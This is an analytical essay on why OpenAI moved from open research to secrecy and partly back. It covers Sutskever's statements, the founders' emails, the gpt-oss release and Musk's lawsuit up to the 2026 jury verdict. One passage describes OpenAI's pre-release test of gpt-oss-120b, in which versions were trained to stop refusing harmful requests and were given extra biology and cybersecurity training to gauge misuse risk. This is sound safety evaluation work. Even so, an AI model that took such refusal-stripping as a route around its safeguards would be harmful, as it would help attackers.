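The day after OpenAI announced GPT-4, its chief scientist and co-founder Ilya Sutskever defended the secrecy in an interview with James Vincent of The Verge, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach, Sutskever answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that it made no sense to open-source AGI if it was going to be extremely powerful. Yet in a private email in 2016 he had already expected OpenAI to become less open.

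Sutskever separated the two reasons more clearly than OpenAI had in its report. He said the current reason was competition, since GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to develop and many companies wanted to do the same. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he said it would become more important once models made it easy to cause great harm. In a separate interview, titled *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why governments and scammers were not misusing GPT more. Sutskever did not point to any large existing harm, and replied that perhaps they had not had much chance to misuse it, though some might already be doing so.

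Sutskever's statement is important evidence about motive, because he had no obvious reason to overstate commercial concerns. But he was speaking about the details of GPT-4, so his statement does not show that competition was also the main reason for withholding GPT-2 or GPT-3.

Vincent also asked whether OpenAI was hiding its training data to avoid copyright lawsuits. Sutskever said that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of weights. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data. Without a description of the data, nobody outside the company could check whether it included any.

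Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what data a model was trained on to predict where it will fail. He compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow. William Falcon, who created the programming tool PyTorch Lightning, accepted that OpenAI had a right to keep business secrets but worried about how outside researchers could suggest fixes when the model went wrong. Researchers can find failures by testing a model through an API, but it is much harder for them to explain a failure or predict one that nobody has tested for.

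Sutskever agreed that it would be good for more people to study the models, and said OpenAI gave some institutions access to do this. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI also promised further technical details to outsiders who could advise it on how much to disclose. These arrangements could protect trade secrets while allowing some scrutiny, but OpenAI still chose who scrutinised it.

Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy but objected to leaving such decisions to individual companies. She wanted independent third parties to have a larger role. Shevlane had made the related point that publishing the weights lets each user do as they like but gives nobody a say over what other users do, so open release is not the same as democratic control. I think this is right. It does not justify letting the developer decide alone,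 but it does mean that critics who want accountability should ask for outside oversight as well as, or instead of, open weights.

### The return to open weights

Sutskever predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise". Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among those who came to doubt this. Answering questions on Reddit on 31 January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight model, he said OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" on openness (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new approach was not the company's top priority (The Decoder, *OpenAI's Altman signals shift in open-source strategy and dwindling lead*).

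The timing suggests that competition was now pushing OpenAI toward open releases. Secrecy is less valuable once rivals give away models that are nearly as good, and a company with no open model may lose developers to them.

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which it called its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 (*Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). Anyone could use and alter them under the Apache 2.0 licence. The larger model had 117 billion weights but could run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. It performed almost as well as o4-mini, one of the smaller models OpenAI sold.

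OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before release in a way it had not tested GPT-2. It acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could retrain the model and that it could not then revoke their access. To simulate such an attack, OpenAI trained versions of the model not to refuse harmful requests and gave them specialised training in biology and cybersecurity. These versions stayed below the level of ability that OpenAI classes as "High" risk. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their suggestions.

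OpenAI also compared the model with open models that other developers had already released. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those open models scored close to the version that OpenAI had deliberately made more dangerous. OpenAI had reasoned similarly about copies of GPT-2 in 2019.

These tests are much better evidence than the monitoring of GPT-2, which looked for actual misuse, because they measured what a capable attacker could do. But OpenAI set the threshold itself, and it cannot recall the weights if people later find better ways to retrain them. The model card gave the architecture and the computing time, which OpenAI had withheld for GPT-4. It described the data only in general terms, so gpt-oss is open-weight but not strictly open source.

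By September 2026 open models were common and performed nearly as well as the best closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites a ranking in which the top four models were closed and the next four open, and estimates that open models were about four months behind. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, favours openness, but the ranking came from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Mozilla also reports that the US government had debated a ban and decided against it.

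Sutskever was therefore wrong to predict that everyone would soon consider open-sourcing unwise. The popularity of open models cannot settle whether it is unwise, however. His argument was about models powerful enough to make great harm easy, and OpenAI released gpt-oss only after concluding that it was not that powerful.

OpenAI still keeps its leading models on its own servers. In autumn 2026 it listed a series of GPT-6 models that it offered through ChatGPT and its API, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*). It still uses gpt-oss for some public work. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* reported speed tests of the company's new chip running gpt-oss-120b.

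## The emails and Musk's lawsuit over what "open" meant

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it was also in court over Musk's claim that it should never have closed its earlier models. Musk, who had left the company's board in 2018, first sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI on 29 February 2024.

In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) alleged that he, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" in 2015. Under its alleged terms, OpenAI would be a nonprofit that developed AGI for humanity's benefit. It would be open-source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations", and could not use commercial reasons to justify secrecy. Musk argued that the certificate of incorporation and several emails recorded these terms, but he did not point to a signed contract.

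This version of the promise is stricter than the certificate, in which OpenAI promised only that it would "seek to" open-source technology "when applicable". The clause does not ban commercial secrecy or make safety the only exception. Musk therefore needed the emails as evidence that the founders had understood the vague clause in his stricter sense.

Musk dated the breach to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 without describing its design. Fortune (2023) reported that he was already among the critics questioning OpenAI's direction that week. His complaint alleged "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things a client believes but cannot yet prove, that the secrecy was "primarily driven by commercial considerations, not safety". Sutskever had already given this claim some support when he told The Verge that competition was the main reason for the secrecy at the time.

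Musk criticized the earlier models much less harshly. He said the full release of GPT-2 was what the agreement contemplated, without mentioning that OpenAI had delayed it for nearly nine months. He conceded that OpenAI had published a paper on GPT-3 detailed enough for others to "create similar models themselves", even though it had licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft. Since OpenAI had withheld GPT-3's weights, Musk was in effect accepting a detailed paper as open enough.

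The concession makes the alleged promise more believable, because it fits what laboratories usually meant by openness in 2015. But it conflicts with another of Musk's claims, that OpenAI broke the agreement by putting GPT-4 behind a "paywall", because OpenAI had charged for GPT-3 too.

Musk also claimed that GPT-4 was already AGI, citing Microsoft researchers who had called it an early and incomplete version of AGI. If he was right, Microsoft's licence didn't cover GPT-4, because it covered only technology short of AGI. But the claim weakened his argument about secrecy. If GPT-4 was AGI, OpenAI had a much better safety reason for withholding its design, and Musk's own version of the agreement allowed withholding for safety reasons.

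### OpenAI's reply and Sutskever's email

OpenAI (2024) answered on 5 March with a blog post by Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two colleagues. They wrote that Musk had understood the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". They argued that OpenAI was instead sharing its technology by offering a free version that hundreds of millions of people used. Their main evidence on openness was an email Sutskever sent Musk on 2 January 2016.

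That exchange began when an unnamed critic wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. The critic recommended a blog post on the subject, and Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever replied that the post was about a "hard takeoff", a sudden rise in an AI system's abilities. He wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware to build an unsafe system.

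Sutskever concluded that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI after its built", but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

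In the body of its post, OpenAI quoted this passage only as far as "share the science" and replaced the parenthesis with an ellipsis. It attached the emails, and Willison (2024) quoted the parenthesis the next day, so OpenAI was not hiding it. But people who read only the body of the post would not have learned that Sutskever favoured full sharing for the time being, or that he wanted it partly to attract staff.

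Big Technology's *After Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*, a commentary from the same week, cited the parenthesis as proof that openness was "mostly a recruiting tactic". That goes too far, because both drafts of the launch announcement that Musk and Altman exchanged on 8 December 2015 included the goal of spreading AI technology "as broadly as possible" so that a few people would not control it. But Musk also wrote in that exchange that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent". The founders seem to have believed in sharing and also known that it helped them hire.

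### What the other emails add

Musk had also quoted selectively. In his complaint, he quoted Altman's June 2015 proposal that a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and his own reply, "Agree on all". He left out a sentence in Altman's email about deciding what to open-source. He also quoted the draft of OpenAI's Charter without its forecast that OpenAI would publish less.

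The lawsuit made more of the founders' emails public in November 2024, and OpenAI (2024) published another set on 13 December. Most are about whether to create a for-profit company and who would control it, and only a few concern openness.

| Date | Proposal sent to Musk | Reason for sharing less | Musk's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2015 | Altman: have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't" | None given | "Agree on all" |
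| 20 November 2015 | Altman: require the board's consent to release technology that might endanger humanity | Safety | Objected to other parts of the plan |
| 2 January 2016 | Sutskever: become less open as AI gets closer | Safety | "Yup" |
| 21 March 2016 | Brockman: tell *Wired* magazine that OpenAI might not immediately share a dangerous technology | Safety | "Sounds good" |
| 2 April 2018 | Altman: publish a Charter that forecasts less publishing | Safety and security | "Sounds fine" |

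Musk's "Yup", sent within five minutes, is weak evidence by itself because Sutskever had made several claims and we cannot tell which of them Musk had thought about. The other replies make the "Yup" much harder to dismiss. Musk had five chances in three years to object to limits on openness and took none. I think he clearly knew that OpenAI did not intend to share everything forever.

But this does not mean Musk agreed to what OpenAI did with GPT-4. When the founders gave a reason for sharing less, it was safety or security, and Musk's version of the agreement already allowed for safety. None of them proposed keeping a model's design secret to protect sales. Sutskever's remark about not sharing the science is unconditional, but it comes at the end of an argument about dangerous AI, so OpenAI has to take it out of context to apply it to commercial secrecy.

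The closest thing to a commercial reason came from Andrej Karpathy, who worked on AI at Tesla, Musk's car company. On 31 January 2018, Karpathy warned Musk that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but kept doing research in the open, it might just be helping Google "for free". Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever and called Karpathy "exactly right". Musk therefore approved, at least in passing, of an email that included a competitive argument against openness, but his own comment was about funding. He thought only Tesla could pay for a serious rival to Google.

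### Private emails and public promises

The emails weaken Musk's complaint far more than anyone else's, because he can hardly claim that a plan he knew about deceived him. OpenAI says that other donors gave more than $90 million, and nothing suggests that they had seen Sutskever's email. Eight months after Sutskever sent it, OpenAI told the IRS that it intended to make its research "freely available to the public". A private understanding among the founders could not weaken that statement for people who relied on it.

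A court could still use the emails to interpret "when applicable" in the certificate. They suggest that the founders expected open-sourcing to apply to early research but not to dangerous later systems. Brockman's answer for *Wired* is better evidence than Musk's "Yup". A fact checker had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman proposed to reply that this was the best approach in the short term but might not be later, and that OpenAI would always give away the benefits. He wrote this for publication, so he was not trying to keep the plan private.

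### Sutskever in 2016 and 2023

In his 2016 email, Sutskever had already made the argument he gave The Verge in 2023 for calling OpenAI's earlier openness "wrong". If he expected in 2016 that OpenAI would share less as it got closer to AGI, its later secrecy was partly planned.

Sutskever may have meant that OpenAI's public position had been wrong, because outsiders had heard the promise to share but not the private reservation. Or he may have thought that OpenAI should have stopped sharing sooner, since he had not said when "the short and possibly medium term" would end. Both readings fit the email. It is much less likely that he had once wanted to open-source AGI and then changed his mind.

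In 2016, OpenAI was competing for researchers, and sharing its work helped to attract them. By 2023, it was competing for customers against companies that could copy its methods, so competition now favoured secrecy. In both years, Sutskever expected safety to become a stronger reason for secrecy later.

### From a contract to a charitable trust

In March 2024, OpenAI's lawyers called Musk's suit "frivolous" and "incoherent", according to Fortune (2024). Musk dropped the suit and filed a new one in federal court that August, adding claims under a racketeering law (AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*).

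The new case came to depend on a charitable trust, which arises when someone gives property for a specific charitable purpose and the recipient must use it for that purpose. This allowed Musk to argue about openness without proving that the founders had made a contract. In October 2025, after the judge ordered him to choose between some of his claims, he dropped the claim that OpenAI had broken an implied contract.

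In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's reorganisation while the case continued. At that stage, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she found some of the emails "highly suggestive" but considered the existence of a trust "a toss-up".

OpenAI (2025) then asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial. It argued that Musk had no right to enforce a trust, partly because he had donated through intermediaries. It also denied making any false statement that he could sue over, and argued that he had missed the three-year deadline for claiming fraud.

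Gonzalez Rogers rejected these arguments in January 2026 in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She put Musk's donations at about $38 million. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), she wrote that the evidence was unclear, but that Musk claimed to have donated on the conditions "that OpenAI be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit". On a summary judgment motion, a judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the party opposing it, in this case Musk. Her ruling meant that a jury could reasonably consider whether there was an open-source condition, but she did not find that there was one.

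The order also contains strong evidence that a commercial deal limited what OpenAI could share. In July 2019, Microsoft obtained an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models, which Gonzalez Rogers did not name, and the model could not be open source during that year. The open-source clause was still in OpenAI's certificate when it signed this agreement. The order gives no safety reason for the restriction, though OpenAI could reply that delaying one model for a year was compatible with "seeking" to open-source technology "when applicable".

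In March 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, heard about Altman's plans for a commercial venture and wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded "an open effort" so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott was guessing about the donors, but his email shows that a well-informed outsider had understood the original project to be open.

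Some of the most damaging evidence was about the nonprofit, not openness. In September 2017, Brockman assured Musk through a colleague that he wanted to keep the nonprofit structure. In private notes that November, he wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they switched to a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". These notes helped Musk argue that the founders had misled him, but they do not show what anyone had promised to open-source.

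### The trial and the verdict

The three-week trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Altman and OpenAI denied that they had ever promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Altman's stated reason for removing the open-source clause was to avoid speeding up competitors, according to KTVU's notes on OpenAI's closing argument. That could be a safety reason, if he feared a race, or a commercial one.

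The case was decided on timing, which made a public post Musk had written in September 2020 awkward for him. After Microsoft licensed GPT-3, he wrote that this "does seem like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He had made his last payment to OpenAI on 14 September, eight days before the companies announced the licence. Notes from a meeting that October record Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying that the company needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai".

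The post supports Musk's account of what he thought "open" meant. His lawyers said in a motion that he founded his own AI company, xAI, in March 2023 because of his "longstanding commitments to open-source AI" (quoted in US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). OpenAI called the lawsuit harassment. The post is better evidence of Musk's views than either statement, because he wrote it before he had a rival AI company to promote or a lawsuit to win.

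The post also suggests that Musk knew about the problem in 2020. California's three-year limit for filing fraud claims starts when the plaintiff discovers the relevant facts. If that period started with the post, it ran out in September 2023, five months before his first lawsuit.

Musk's original complaint contains a possible argument that he sued in time. If the GPT-3 paper kept OpenAI's technology open enough, the breach came only with GPT-4 in 2023. But in 2020 he had called the GPT-3 licence the opposite of open. In October 2022 he also told Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch". That grievance was recent enough to sue over, but it concerned money, not the secrecy of the models.

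On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have decided differently, but she accepted it the same day and dismissed his claims.

OpenAI therefore won without a ruling on whether its founders had promised to open-source its technology, or whether such a promise allowed commercial secrecy. An appeal would go to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. Musk would have to get the finding on timing overturned before any court could decide those questions.
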